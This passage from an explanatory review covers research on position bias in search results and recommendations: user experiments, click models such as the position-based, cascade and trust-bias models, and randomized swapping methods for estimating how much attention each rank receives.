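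Satisficing fits the Dublin results and most of the Cornell results well, but it fits the information tasks at MSN Search less well. A satisficer who reads from the top should either stop at rank 1 or click the right answer on reaching it at rank 2. Yet 11 of the 17 people who looked at the right answer at rank 2 did not click it straight away. Some of them may have glanced at it after making up their minds, but deference to the order is at least as good an explanation.

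Keane and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a search engine learns from clicks, a page that reaches the top early will collect clicks because of its position, and those clicks will help keep it there.

### Hamburg, ten years later

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the Cornell experiment in April 2016 with German undergraduates, most of them studying library and information management. Twenty-five students completed ten tasks each, again with normal, swapped or reversed results. The researchers wrote new questions about Hamburg and Germany, fixed the queries in advance and left only ten ordinary results on each page. After each task, the students rated the relevance of all ten snippets and the ten pages behind them from 0 to 100.

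The time students spent looking followed the Cornell pattern. They viewed the results page for an average of 37.6 seconds per task in the reversed version, 23.4 in the swapped version and 16.5 in the normal one. Their clicks did not follow that pattern, as about half of the first clicks still went to Google's best result when it moved from first place to last.

The table compares how often people clicked the best result first, before and after the researchers moved it. The Hamburg figures are approximate.

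| Experiment | Move | Share choosing it at the top | Share choosing it after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Rank 1 to 2 | 80% | 55% |
| Hamburg | Rank 1 to 10 | 80% | 50% |
| Dublin | Rank 1 to 10 | 70% | 10% |
| MSN Search, website tasks | Rank 1 to 8 | 78% | 22% |
| MSN Search, information tasks | Rank 1 to 8 | 89% | 0% |

Position still mattered in Hamburg, where students picked the best result about 25 percentage points less often when it was moved down one place. But they were far better than people in the other experiments at finding it lower on the page.

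Using a statistical model, Schultheiß and colleagues found that position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but less on what they clicked. The model gives each factor an F value, which compares the variation the factor accounts for with the variation left unexplained. For looking, the F value was 7.5 for position and 3.6 for relevance. For clicking, it was 8.3 for position and 33.7 for relevance. F values measure the strength of the evidence more directly than the size of an effect, but the contrast is large.

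Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that courses on web searching may have made their students rely less on the ranking. This is plausible, but they did not test students from other subjects for comparison. They also suggest that people had become better at searching in the ten years since the Cornell study. Two much larger experiments from 2017 and later still found clear effects of rank, so this improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

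The method probably explains much of the difference. Students who had to rate twenty items after every task knew from the second task onwards that they would need to consider the whole list. An experimenter was also in the room. Even on normal pages, the students looked for 16.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 at Cornell, although the two studies may have measured viewing time somewhat differently.

The queries may also have mattered. In Hamburg, Google's first result received up to 80% of first clicks on normal pages, so it was often clearly the right one. The Cornell students wrote their own queries, and the judges often preferred Google's second result to its first. People can more easily spot a clearly better result lower down the page than one that is only slightly better. This helps to explain the gap between Hamburg and Cornell but not the gap between Hamburg and Dublin, where the top result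 was nearly as dominant.

Another problem is that the students rated the results after they had clicked. People may rate a result more highly once they have chosen it, which would exaggerate the influence of relevance in the model. Schultheiß and colleagues consider it an advantage that the same person both clicked and judged, since relevance depends on the reader. Even if the ratings were biased, the main difference from the earlier experiments would remain, because the first clicks on the bottom result do not depend on the ratings.

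### Ten million shuffled recommendations

The laboratory experiments all used small groups and assigned tasks. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of order on people doing their own work. The study's recommender system suggested related articles to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a program for managing references. Over five months in 2017, it delivered about 1.6 million lists of six articles each. It put roughly half of the recommendations in random order. Deliberately randomizing the order in this way, called a randomization intervention, lets researchers measure the effect of rank.

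People still clicked the top recommendation more often than average when the lists were shuffled. Shuffling makes the items at all six ranks equally relevant on average, so readers without position bias would click every rank at the same rate. On Sowiport, people clicked 0.189% of the recommendations in first place, 53% above the 0.123% average for all ranks. On JabRef, they clicked 1.276% of those in first place, 87% above the 0.683% average.

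For JabRef, shuffling the list barely changed the click rate for the top position, which was 1.281% with the system's own order and 1.276% with a random one. For Sowiport, shuffling lowered the rate from 0.243% to 0.189%, so the quality of the first item had some effect on clicks there.

Readers still responded to relevance. The system occasionally recommended articles picked at random from the whole collection, and Sowiport users clicked only 0.012% of these, about a tenth of the usual rate. Collins and colleagues also tracked the article the system had ranked most relevant. Wherever it appeared in the shuffled lists, it drew about 29% more clicks than articles in that position normally did. On Sowiport, an article therefore gained more from being shown first than from being the system's top choice. But the system's ranking was only an estimate of relevance, and all six articles were usually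 somewhat relevant, so readers may have seen little difference between them.

The study was much larger than the laboratory experiments, so its basic finding is much firmer. It is less detailed, though, because Collins and colleagues did not record eye movements. People clicked about one recommendation in 800, and many visitors probably never looked at the list.

Collins and colleagues cite two small user studies of recommendation lists. In one, position had no effect. In the other, an item's desirability mattered more than its position when people were encouraged to examine the list closely. The second study fits the idea that rating every snippet made the Hamburg students rely less on rank.

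### Rank raised clicks but not credibility

If people click top results because they trust the search engine, they might also consider those results more trustworthy. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman tested this in three online experiments with 3,196 Americans, reported in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) and in a peer-reviewed version, *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (2024).

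Each participant saw a page that looked like Google or, in some groups, DuckDuckGo, with a question about Covid-19 and ten results. The researchers put the accurate results in random order, and in some groups they placed a false result among the top three. Participants clicked the one result they would use to answer the question. The researchers then highlighted one result on the same page, greyed out the others and asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that it was trustworthy. Participants in the first experiment rated three results, and the others rated one.

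The odds of a click on an accurate result fell by 16% with each step down the list, so the odds at rank 10 were about a fifth of those at rank 1. In the first experiment, an accurate result in first place had a 22% chance of being chosen, about twice what it would have been if clicks were spread evenly. Participants had to scroll to the bottom of the page to continue, so a failure to scroll can't explain the difference, though they may have skimmed the lower results.

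Rank had no detectable effect on the trustworthiness ratings. This held for clicked and unclicked results, for well-known and unfamiliar sources, and for questions on which medical experts disagreed. The scale was sensitive enough to detect other differences, since participants rated clicked results 0.69 points higher than unclicked ones and false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues argue that people take a high rank as a sign of relevance, not credibility. They add that other researchers have widely misread Pan and colleagues, whose title refers to trust in Google's ability to put the most relevant results first. They also misread the Hamburg study by Schultheiß and colleagues, citing it as evidence that clicks follow rank more than relevance when it found that clicks follow relevance more than rank.

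The finding limits what trust bias can mean, but does not rule it out. Rank might still make a result seem more relevant. Participants also rated relevance, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues used those ratings only to check how closely they matched the trustworthiness ratings. The rating task may also have weakened any effect of rank, because participants considered one highlighted result by itself, whereas a searcher has to choose among ten.

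In the third experiment, some participants saw a warning banner above the results. With a banner that Google uses, which warned that the results were changing quickly, the odds of a click fell by 21% for each step down the list. With one that the researchers wrote, which warned that the reputations of the sources were unknown, the odds fell by 14%. These two drops differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the 17% drop without a banner. The warning about sources also lowered trust in accurate results by 0.23 points, while trust in false results stayed as low as before.

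## Do people overlook lower results or defer to the ranking?

People probably both overlook lower results and defer to the ranking, but clicks alone can't show how much each contributes. Researchers use click models to separate the two effects. In the simplest models, rank affects only whether people look at a result, while in later ones it also affects how they judge a result they have seen.

### Readers who look or don't look

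Researchers call the simplest click model, the product of examination and relevance, the position-based model:

P(click) = θ_k × γ

where γ is the chance that the item is relevant to the person searching. Suppose readers look at rank 1 in 80% of searches and at rank 5 in 20%. An item with a relevance of 0.5 gets a click in 40% of searches at rank 1 and 10% at rank 5. For an item with a relevance of 0.1, the figures are 8% and 2%. Both items get four times as many clicks at rank 1, because relevance cancels out of the ratio and leaves θ_1/θ_5.

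Demsyn-Jones (2024) points out in *Position bias in features* that average click rates exaggerate this ratio because better items tend to rank higher. If average relevance were 0.5 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 5, the readers in this example would look at rank 1 four times as often as rank 5 but click on it eight times as often.

The position-based model describes overlooking well, but it doesn't account for the other results on the page. Under the model, a reader is as likely to look at rank 5 after finding a perfect answer at rank 1 as after finding nothing useful.

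### Readers who stop at a good result

Craswell and colleagues proposed the cascade model in 2008. The reader starts at the top, considers one item at a time, clicks the first relevant one and stops. If γ_k is the relevance of the item at rank k, then

P(click at rank k) = γ_k × (1 − γ_1) × (1 − γ_2) × … × (1 − γ_{k−1})

Everything after γ_k is the chance that the reader reaches rank k. If the first two items have relevances of 0.5 and 0.2, then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of readers reach the third. If the first two each have a relevance of 0.1, 81% reach it. An item can therefore lose about half its readers without changing in rank or quality, because better items appear above it. This model is close to the satisficing explanation that Keane and colleagues favoured for their Dublin results.

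The cascade model allows only one click per search. It also requires the reader to have looked at everything above the clicked item and nothing below it, which was often untrue of the Cornell students. Under the model, a person who clicks nothing has considered and rejected every result on the page, so it cannot represent someone who gives up after three results.

Dupret and Piwowarski loosened these rules in the user browsing model, which lets readers skip items and click several. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* describes the chance of looking at an item in this model as depending on the item's rank and its distance from the last item the reader clicked. A page of ten results therefore needs 55 examination probabilities instead of ten, because the last click could have been at any higher rank or nowhere. The model also leaves out whether the last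 page the reader opened was any good, which surely affects whether they keep looking.

In all three models, rank does not affect a reader's opinion of an item once the reader has seen it. A researcher who fits one of these models to clicks from readers who defer to the ranking will therefore mistake that deference for inattention.

Other readers compare several items before choosing one. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) considers a person who looks at every item and picks one with a probability equal to its share of the total relevance. If an item has a relevance of 0.2 and its competitors add up to 0.6, it gets 25% of the choices. Doubling its relevance to 0.4 raises its share to only 40%. This reader overlooks nothing and doesn't defer to the order, but the usual corrections for position bias still fail. Oosterhuis proves that methods which adjust each click separately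 and average the results can recover relevance only if the chance of a click rises linearly with relevance. The cascade model meets this condition because the chance of reaching an item doesn't depend on that item.

### Readers who judge an item by its rank

The Cornell students' preference for the first link, even after the researchers had swapped the top two, suggested that people trust the order. In 2019 Aman Agarwal and colleagues built this idea into a click model, which Vardasbi and colleagues explain and develop further. It separates an item's real relevance from the relevance a reader perceives. The reader still looks at rank k with probability θ_k, but may then misjudge what is there. A relevant item, once seen, has a chance ε⁺_k of seeming relevant, and an irrelevant item has a chance ε⁻_k. The chance of a click becomes

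P(click) = θ_k × [ε⁺_k × γ + ε⁻_k × (1 − γ)]

The first term in the brackets covers relevant items that the reader recognizes, and the second covers irrelevant items that the reader mistakes for relevant ones. For a reader who never makes a mistake, ε⁺ is 1, ε⁻ is 0 and the formula reduces to the position-based model. Trust bias is present when ε⁺ and ε⁻, the chances that the reader judges a relevant or an irrelevant item to be relevant, vary with rank.

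This example uses invented values for two ranks. At rank 1, θ is 0.8, ε⁺ is 0.95 and ε⁻ is 0.25. At rank 5, θ is 0.2, ε⁺ is 0.9 and ε⁻ is 0.05. For an item with a relevance of 0.5, the chance of a click is 0.8 × (0.475 + 0.125) = 0.48 at rank 1 and 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.025) = 0.095 at rank 5. The table repeats the calculation for other items.

| Relevance γ | Chance of a click at rank 1 | Chance of a click at rank 5 | Ratio of clicks | Ratio of examination |
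|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.4% | 16.3% | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 48.0% | 9.5% | 5.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 2.7% | 9.5 | 4 |
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 20 | 4 |

Readers look at rank 1 four times as often as rank 5, whatever the item. If rank affected only whether readers looked, every item would get four times as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 5. Instead, the ratio is larger for less relevant items, because a high rank also makes readers more likely to click an item they have looked at, and this effect is proportionally largest for the least relevant items. A click ratio that changes with relevance is therefore a sign that rank affects more than whether readers look.

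A constant ratio does not rule out trust bias, though. Vardasbi and colleagues show that the ratio stays constant whenever ε⁺ and ε⁻ fall in the same proportion from one rank to another. They consider this too unlikely to happen in practice. That may be too confident, since a reader who was half as willing to click on anything at rank 5 as at a higher rank would produce this pattern.

Correcting for examination alone also leaves trust bias in place. Suppose an item with a relevance of 0.1 appears at both ranks. Dividing its click rates by θ gives 0.32 at rank 1 and 0.135 at rank 5, so the item seems more than twice as relevant at rank 1. Vardasbi and colleagues first subtract the clicks that an irrelevant item would get at each rank, which is 0.20 at rank 1 and 0.01 at rank 5. They then divide the remainder by θ × (ε⁺ − ε⁻), which is 0.56 at rank 1 and 0.17 at rank 5. The result is the correct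 value of 0.1 at both ranks, but only because the example supplies the right values of θ and ε.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated these values for the top five ranks in searches of email and other personal documents. In the approximation Vardasbi and colleagues give, ε⁺ falls only from 0.98 at rank 1 to 0.94 at rank 5, while ε⁻ falls to a fifth of its initial value. People recognized relevant items almost equally well at all five ranks, and trust in the ranking mainly led them to click irrelevant items near the top.

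Guan and Cutrell's experiment on MSN Search suggests a very different pattern for people looking for information on the web. Of the people who looked at the right result, the share who clicked it (an estimate of ε⁺) fell from 0.94 when it was at rank 1 to 0.35 at rank 2 and 0.19 at rank 4. The samples are tiny, and the estimates count only clicks on the first visit to the results page, so someone who tried the top result first is counted as having passed over the right one. The contrast still makes sense if rank matters most when people are unsure from the snippet, since they can usually recognize their own email from its subject line.

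### One attention curve for every search

A ratio of clicks can also change with relevance without trust bias. The position-based model uses the same examination probabilities for every search. If people looking for a company's website stop at the top while people reading about an illness go through the whole page, a researcher who pools their clicks will mix a steep decline in examination with a shallow one. If the two kinds of search also differ in how relevant their results are, the ratio will vary with relevance.

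*Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* tested the assumption that one curve fits all queries. Its model still multiplies examination by relevance but fits a separate curve for each query, measured relative to rank 1. The researchers could fit these curves because some results changed rank during the month their click log covered. The curves had similar shapes but very different slopes. At rank 6, the curve for "yahoofinance" had fallen to 0.01% of its value at rank 1, compared with about 13% for "types of snakes", 29% for "writing desks" and 93% for "brain tumor symptoms".

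The separate curves also predicted clicks better. The researchers set aside about 85,000 combinations of query, result and rank, fitted the models to the remaining data and compared predicted click rates with actual ones. The average error was 29% with separate curves, 39% with one curve for all queries and 43% with the user browsing model. The user browsing model did better than the single curve on perplexity, another measure of fit, but separate curves did best on both measures. Their predictions still differed from the true click rate by more than a quarter in almost half of the cases.

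This is good evidence against using one curve for every search, but weaker evidence that examination varies so much. The researchers inferred the curves from clicks, so each curve includes every effect of rank on clicks for that query. Someone who types "yahoofinance" probably finds the site at the top and leaves, as in the cascade model. Results also did not move between ranks at random. A result might have slipped to rank 6 because it had become less useful, and the model would count the lost clicks as position bias.

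The paper also describes a check that avoids pooling different queries. If two results for the same query have each appeared at the same two ranks, the position-based model predicts that the ratio of clicks between those ranks will be the same for both results. The researchers tested this prediction, along with versions that link more results and ranks, in 218,143 cases. They measured each mismatch as a difference in natural logarithms, so a perfect fit would give zero. The median mismatch was as high as about 1, and they called the result inconclusive. However, the mismatches were small compared with the overall size of the logarithms, and they took this as mild support for the model.

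Mismatches of that size could easily mask trust bias. In the invented example, the ratios of 5.1 and 9.5 differ by only 0.63 on the same scale. The researchers also ignored the direction of each mismatch, which would be the easiest way to spot trust bias, because the weaker of the two results should consistently lose more clicks when it moves down.

### How much clicks can identify

Even if the position-based model were exactly right, researchers could not tell from clicks alone what share of readers look at each rank. Examination probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with a relevance of 0.5 produce the same click probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1, as examination probabilities of 1 and 0.25 with a relevance of 0.4. Researchers usually set the examination value at rank 1 to a fixed number and express the others relative to it. They can then estimate how steeply attention falls, but not what share of readers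 looked at the top result.

To learn even that much, they need items that have appeared at different ranks. Hager and colleagues, building on a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues, show that the ranks must form a connected chain. Suppose some items have appeared at both ranks 1 and 2 and others at both ranks 3 and 4, but no item has appeared in both pairs. Then a researcher can compare rank 1 with rank 2 and rank 3 with rank 4, but not rank 1 with rank 3. Ordinary logs rarely contain a complete chain, though shuffling the results creates the missing links. In the query-specific study, all ten ranks were linked for only 2,614 of the 128,211 queries, or about 2%.

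Hager and colleagues also found a way to estimate the effect of rank without these movements. If relevance depends smoothly on measurable features of an item, such as how often the query words appear in it, similar items at different ranks can be treated as the same item. They tested this in simulations with a million search sessions. Their model could not recover the true effect of rank from a fixed order when it used a separate relevance value for every item, but it recovered the effect exactly when it used features, provided that its assumptions matched the simulated behaviour.

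Results were worse when the assumptions were wrong. In one simulation, the ranking system used 136 features, but the click model had only the first 100. This biased the estimated effect of rank, and the bias grew as the order became more fixed. Some error remained even when the order was completely random. The simulated readers never deferred to the ranking in a way the click model left out, so these tests don't show how large the error would be if readers did.

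A good ranking may make the problem worse. In *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that when a ranking is good, methods that estimate relevance and examination together mistake some of the relevance at the top for attention, and so overestimate how often people look there. Hager and colleagues confirm this only under certain conditions, proving that the ranking's quality causes no error when the data can identify the model and the model captures people's behaviour perfectly. No model does, so the warning probably holds for most real search engines.

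Oosterhuis points out that a close fit between a model and the clicks doesn't show that the model's estimates are right. With unlimited data and a correct model, the true values give the best possible fit, but other values may fit equally well. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis therefore replace single estimates with a range of plausible values for each rank's examination probability and each item's relevance. Their experiments suggest that these ranges are useful indications of uncertainty, but they acknowledge that in theory the method can shrink every range to a single point, so they treat the ranges as a rough guide. They also model examination and relevance as independent, although the two uncertainties are linked in the position-based model, where overestimating one forces the estimate of the other to be too low.

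When trust bias is present, shuffling the results cannot separate how many readers look at a rank from how they judge what they see there. Vardasbi and colleagues note that θ affects the chance of a click only through the products θ × ε⁺ and θ × ε⁻. In the invented example, these are 0.18 and 0.01 at rank 5. The products are the same whether 20% of readers look and judge 90% of relevant items and 5% of irrelevant ones to be good, or 80% look and judge only 22.5% and 1.25% to be good. At least 18% of readers must have looked, because ε⁺ cannot exceed 1, but narrowing the range further requires a record of where people looked.

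### Showing an item or changing how people judge it

Overlooked items and dismissed items need different remedies. To see how much the choice of remedy matters, suppose 1,000 people are given a list with a relevant item at rank 5, and 180 of them click it. The table shows how many would click if the item were as visible as one at rank 1, and how many would click if readers judged it as they would at rank 1.

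| Explanation of the 180 clicks | Clicks with the visibility of rank 1 | Clicks with the judgement given at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% look, and 90% of them judge it relevant | 720 | 190 |
| 80% look, and 22.5% of them judge it relevant | 180 | 760 |

If most people overlooked the item, making it easier to see, perhaps by fitting more items on the screen, would quadruple its clicks. Changing how people judge it, perhaps by hiding its rank while they assess it, would add only ten clicks. If most people saw the item and marked it down, making it easier to see would add none. Moving it to rank 1 would bring 760 clicks under either explanation, but someone would first have to know that it deserved to be there.

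## How can shuffling results measure the chance that each rank is seen?

When a search engine shows results in random order, the results at every rank are equally relevant on average, so any difference in clicks between ranks must come from rank itself. Researchers can use these differences to estimate how often people look at each rank compared with the top one. As with other click data, the estimates show only relative attention and do not separate it from any trust people have in the ranking.

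### Why random order works

Shuffling gives every result the same chance of landing at every rank, so the average relevance, written γ̄, is the same everywhere. Under the position-based model,

click rate at rank k = θ_k × γ̄

Dividing the rate at rank k by the rate at rank 1 cancels γ̄ and leaves θ_k/θ_1. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, set out this argument for two Google services, email search and file storage search. Nobody has to judge each result's relevance, which is a great advantage when the results are people's private messages.

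### Shuffling the whole list

Wang and colleagues shuffled the top three results in email search and the top five in file storage search for some of the traffic. They measured the harm with mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank over the results people clicked, so a click on the first result counts as 1 and a click on the second as 0.5. Shuffling lowered this measure by 14% in email search and 31% in file storage search. If people had clicked the same ranks regardless of which results were there, the measure would not have changed, so some people evidently clicked the item they wanted even when it had moved down the list.

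Shuffling may also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine*, raises this concern about Thumbtack, a website where customers look for plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Customers who notice that the order makes no sense may stop trusting it. In an extreme case, they might consider a fixed number of professionals with equal care, and the estimated curve would be flat even though they favour the top of a normal list. The Cornell students did look further down when the researchers reversed the results. Thumbtack also feared losing business and damaging its reputation, so it decided against shuffling whole lists.

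### Swapping the first result with a lower one

A less disruptive method swaps only the results at rank 1 and rank k, in a random half of searches. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) explain how this works in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*. Because chance alone decides whether the result that the search engine scores highest appears at rank 1 or rank k, researchers can compare its click rates at the two ranks without knowing how relevant it is.

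Suppose a search engine swaps ranks 1 and 5 in this way, and the same documents get 300 clicks per 1,000 showings at rank 1 and 90 per 1,000 at rank 5. Under the position-based model, θ_5/θ_1 is 90/300, or 0.3, so people look at rank 5 30% as often as rank 1. The table shows three situations that would produce exactly these clicks.

| Share who look at rank 1 | Share who look at rank 5 | Average relevance | Clicks per 1,000 at rank 1 | Clicks per 1,000 at rank 5 |
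|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 300 | 90 |
| 60% | 18% | 0.5 | 300 | 90 |
| 30% | 9% | 1 | 300 | 90 |

The ratio is enough for training a ranking system. The system can count each click at rank 5 as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, clicks at rank 1, and multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which order scores best. But the ratio is not enough to work out what share of readers never see the fifth item, which here could be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

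The ratio also includes any trust bias. If people look at rank 5 half as often as rank 1, and those who look are 60% as likely to click the same document there, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.6, which is again 0.3. As in the earlier example of trust bias, the ratio can vary with the relevance of the swapped documents.

Swap experiments also need a lot of traffic. With 1,000 showings at each rank, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.3 would run from about 0.24 to 0.37, compared with 0.293 to 0.307 for 100,000 showings.

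Agarwal and colleagues ran such swaps in 2018 on a full-text search engine for arXiv, the archive of academic papers. For about half of some 53,000 queries between May and August, they swapped the first result with the one at a randomly chosen rank down to 21. That left only about 1,260 queries for each rank, so the estimated curve had wide confidence intervals.

Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, used data from the same search engine up to December, with swaps in about 61,100 queries. They estimated separate curves for complex queries, which contained operators such as AND or OR, and for simple ones, and the curves differed substantially. They suggest that people who write complex queries are often looking something up and try another query if the first few results don't match, while people who write simple queries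 are exploring and go further down the list.

The click counts don't fit that explanation well. Someone looking up a single paper should rarely need more than one click, but complex queries in the swap experiment drew about 1.3 clicks each, compared with about 0.4 for simple ones. Whatever the reason, the difference between the curves is stronger evidence against using one curve for every search than the earlier comparison of individual queries, because the swaps in this experiment were random.

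### Swapping neighbours

Swapping ranks 1 and 20 puts a much worse result at the top of the page. Swapping neighbouring results does less damage because each moves only one place.

Radlinski and Joachims proposed a method of this kind called FairPairs. For each search, the system randomly pairs either ranks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or ranks 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, leaving rank 1 alone. It then swaps the two results in each pair with probability one half. A click on the lower result of a pair counts as a vote for that result over the one above it.

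Suppose results A and B form a pair. If A gets 80 clicks per 1,000 showings when it is just below B, and B gets 50 when it is just below A, then A is probably more relevant. Both click rates come from the same place on the page, so a low position and distrust of low positions affect them equally. FairPairs can therefore compare two results fairly even when readers defer to the ranking. However, it does not estimate the examination probabilities or how much better one result is than the other.

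The method has two main assumptions. The first is that a reader's clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which particular documents they are. This assumption fails if people skip papers they already know. The second is that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does.

Radlinski and Joachims tested this for about three months on their own search engine for arXiv, recording 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. They had no expert judgements to check against, so they relied on the fiftieth results they had moved into the top eight places, assuming these were usually worse than the other results there. As expected, people clicked the lower place in a pair less often when it held the fiftieth result. The differences were statistically significant for the first five pairs.

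The fiftieth result also slightly reduced clicks on the result directly below it. Radlinski and Joachims think people were more likely to give up after seeing something irrelevant. The position-based model cannot represent this effect, and the cascade model predicts the opposite, because a reader who finds nothing useful at one rank should be more likely to reach the next. But the effect was much smaller than the effect of a result's own relevance.

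To estimate an attention curve from neighbouring swaps, Wang and colleagues used a method called RandPair. It swaps one adjacent pair at a time and compares the click rates at the two ranks. Multiplying the ratios gives the curve:

θ_5/θ_1 = θ_2/θ_1 × θ_3/θ_2 × θ_4/θ_3 × θ_5/θ_4

If the four ratios are 0.6, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.83, their product again gives rank 5 about 0.3 times the attention of rank 1. Errors also multiply, so if each ratio were 5% too low, the product would be nearly 19% too low.

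Swapping the first two results lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 7% in email search and 12% in file storage search. Those drops were about half as large as the ones from shuffling the whole list, or smaller. Swaps further down the list had no statistically reliable effect on this measure.

RandPair and full shuffling gave very similar curves on both services. The two methods compare different sets of documents, so they would probably have disagreed if the effect of rank depended strongly on relevance. But the lists were short, and people can usually recognize their own messages and files, so the agreement might not hold for long lists of unfamiliar documents.

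### Swapping plumbers and cleaners

Demsyn-Jones used RandPair at Thumbtack, measuring how often customers contacted a professional instead of how often they clicked. The company made no swaps for half of its traffic. For each search in the other half, it randomly chose one of eleven pairs of ranks to swap: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on to 10 and 11, or 11 and 19. It did not try to measure every pair on the second page because contacts there were too rare.

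Each swap therefore took place in less than 5% of searches, and the usual first professional still appeared first most of the time. Comparing all contacts at rank 1 with all contacts at rank 2 would still mix the effects of rank and quality. To avoid this, Demsyn-Jones gave equal weight to the professionals usually shown at a rank and those moved there by a swap, as in this invented example.

| Professional's usual rank | Contacts per 100 showings at rank 1 | Contacts per 100 showings at rank 2 |
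|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 10.5 | 7 |

The averages give a ratio of 7/10.5, or 0.67. Comparing the professionals only in their usual places would give 6/12, or 0.5, and make the effect of rank look bigger than it is.

At Thumbtack, the estimated effect fell sharply over the first few ranks and then levelled off. Rank 10, at the bottom of the first page, did slightly better than rank 9, and the effect fell only slightly between ranks 11 and 19. The bias was large, but much smaller than the company's earlier estimates from data without randomization, so Thumbtack had been giving professionals near the bottom too much credit for their contacts and those near the top too little.

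The experiment did little harm. The share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower in the half with swaps, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Demsyn-Jones doubts that rank affects contacts only by changing which professionals customers see. Among customers who had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contacts still fell more steeply with rank than one of the company's estimates of quality did. Trust in the ranking could explain this pattern, although some customers may have scrolled too fast to consider everyone, and the estimate surely missed some of what customers cared about. Results from the swaps would include any influence of that trust in the effect of rank.

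Thumbtack used the estimates to correct each professional's past contact rate, and in a live experiment the new ranking raised the share of visitors who contacted someone by 1.6%. A later version, which also weighted clicks by rank during training, added another 0.7%, though that gain was less certain (p = 0.08). Both versions included other changes, so the corrections may not account for all of the gains.

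### Using swaps that have already happened

Many search engines test several ranking systems at once by assigning searches to them at random. One system may put a document first while another puts it fifth, which amounts to an accidental swap. Agarwal and colleagues call the use of such data "intervention harvesting".

Suppose system A handles 3,000 searches and puts a certain kind of document first, while system B handles 1,000 and puts it fifth. The documents get 900 clicks under A and 90 under B. That is a tenfold difference, but A also showed the documents three times as often. Dividing clicks by showings gives click rates of 30% for A and 9% for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.3, the same as in the deliberate swap.

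Researchers need to work out where the other system would have put the document, but the same query does not have to occur under both systems. The choice of system must not depend on the query. Random assignment guarantees this. When a company instead replaces an old system with a new one, the method works only if people's searches stay much the same after the change.

Agarwal and colleagues combined the evidence from every pair of ranks and checked the results against deliberate swaps. On arXiv, they used three ranking systems of similar accuracy. Only 7% of documents had the same rank under all three. The curve estimated from these differences in rank lay mostly within the confidence interval of the curve from swaps, and its interval was much narrower for about the same number of queries.

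Google Drive, which shows at most five results as a person types, was a harder test. Agarwal and colleagues used 877,689 queries from two weeks in April 2018. The two ranking systems gave identical top fives for 75% of the queries. When the lists differed, about three quarters of the results still kept the same rank, so only about 6% of all results moved, mostly by one rank. There were 92,343 cases of a document that could appear at either rank 4 or rank 5, but only 244 for ranks 1 and 5.

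The harvested estimates were still close to those from deliberate swaps. The swaps came from a different period and a different ranking system, so the comparison assumes that people's habits had not changed in between.

### Estimating from ordinary clicks

Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate the curve without swaps, using expectation-maximization (EM). EM starts with guesses for the examination probabilities and each result's relevance, then uses them to estimate what happened when people didn't click.

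Suppose the current guesses are 0.3 for the chance that a person looks at rank 5 and 0.5 for a result's relevance. The chance of no click is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. The chance that the person looks and rejects the result is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.15. So if there was no click, the chance that the person looked is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. The method counts each such showing as 0.18 of a look and each click as a full look, then averages them to get a new value for the rank. It updates relevance in a similar way and repeats both steps until the values settle.

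People rarely repeat the same search of their own email, so the method cannot estimate relevance separately for each message. Wang and colleagues instead predicted relevance from measurable features.

They tested the method on about four million queries a week from each service. The table shows how much each correction improved mean reciprocal rank, compared with training on uncorrected clicks.

| Service | Correction from swaps | Correction from ordinary clicks |
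|---|---|---|
| Email | +2.14% | +1.95% |
| File storage | +0.15% | −0.07% |

For email, the correction based on ordinary clicks did almost as well as the one based on swaps. For file storage, neither correction helped much. The scores used weights from the swap experiment, so this test assumed that the swap estimates were right.

The method did worse when Agarwal and colleagues tried it on Google Drive the following year. Its estimates were far from those obtained with swaps, though closer than raw click rates. Two of the method's inventors, Wang and Najork, co-wrote the Google Drive paper. The method's weakness is probably its prediction of relevance, which is also the problem the search engine was trying to solve. The earlier simulations showed that if the prediction leaves out features that the ranking system uses, the estimated effect of rank can be biased.

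### Opening a hotel page and booking a room

In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) used a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its results. Rank affected which hotels people looked into, but not whether they bought after looking into one. Ursu concludes that a high rank makes a hotel easier to find without making people expect more of it or value it more.

Ursu estimated the average effect of position at $1.92, lower than previous estimates from data without experimental variation. Thumbtack's estimate also fell when the company began to randomize results. Both findings fit the idea that ordinary data exaggerate the effect of rank because good rankings place better results higher. However, Ursu kept only about 4.5 million of the 9.9 million observations in the Expedia data, after removing errors such as hotel prices above $19 million a night.

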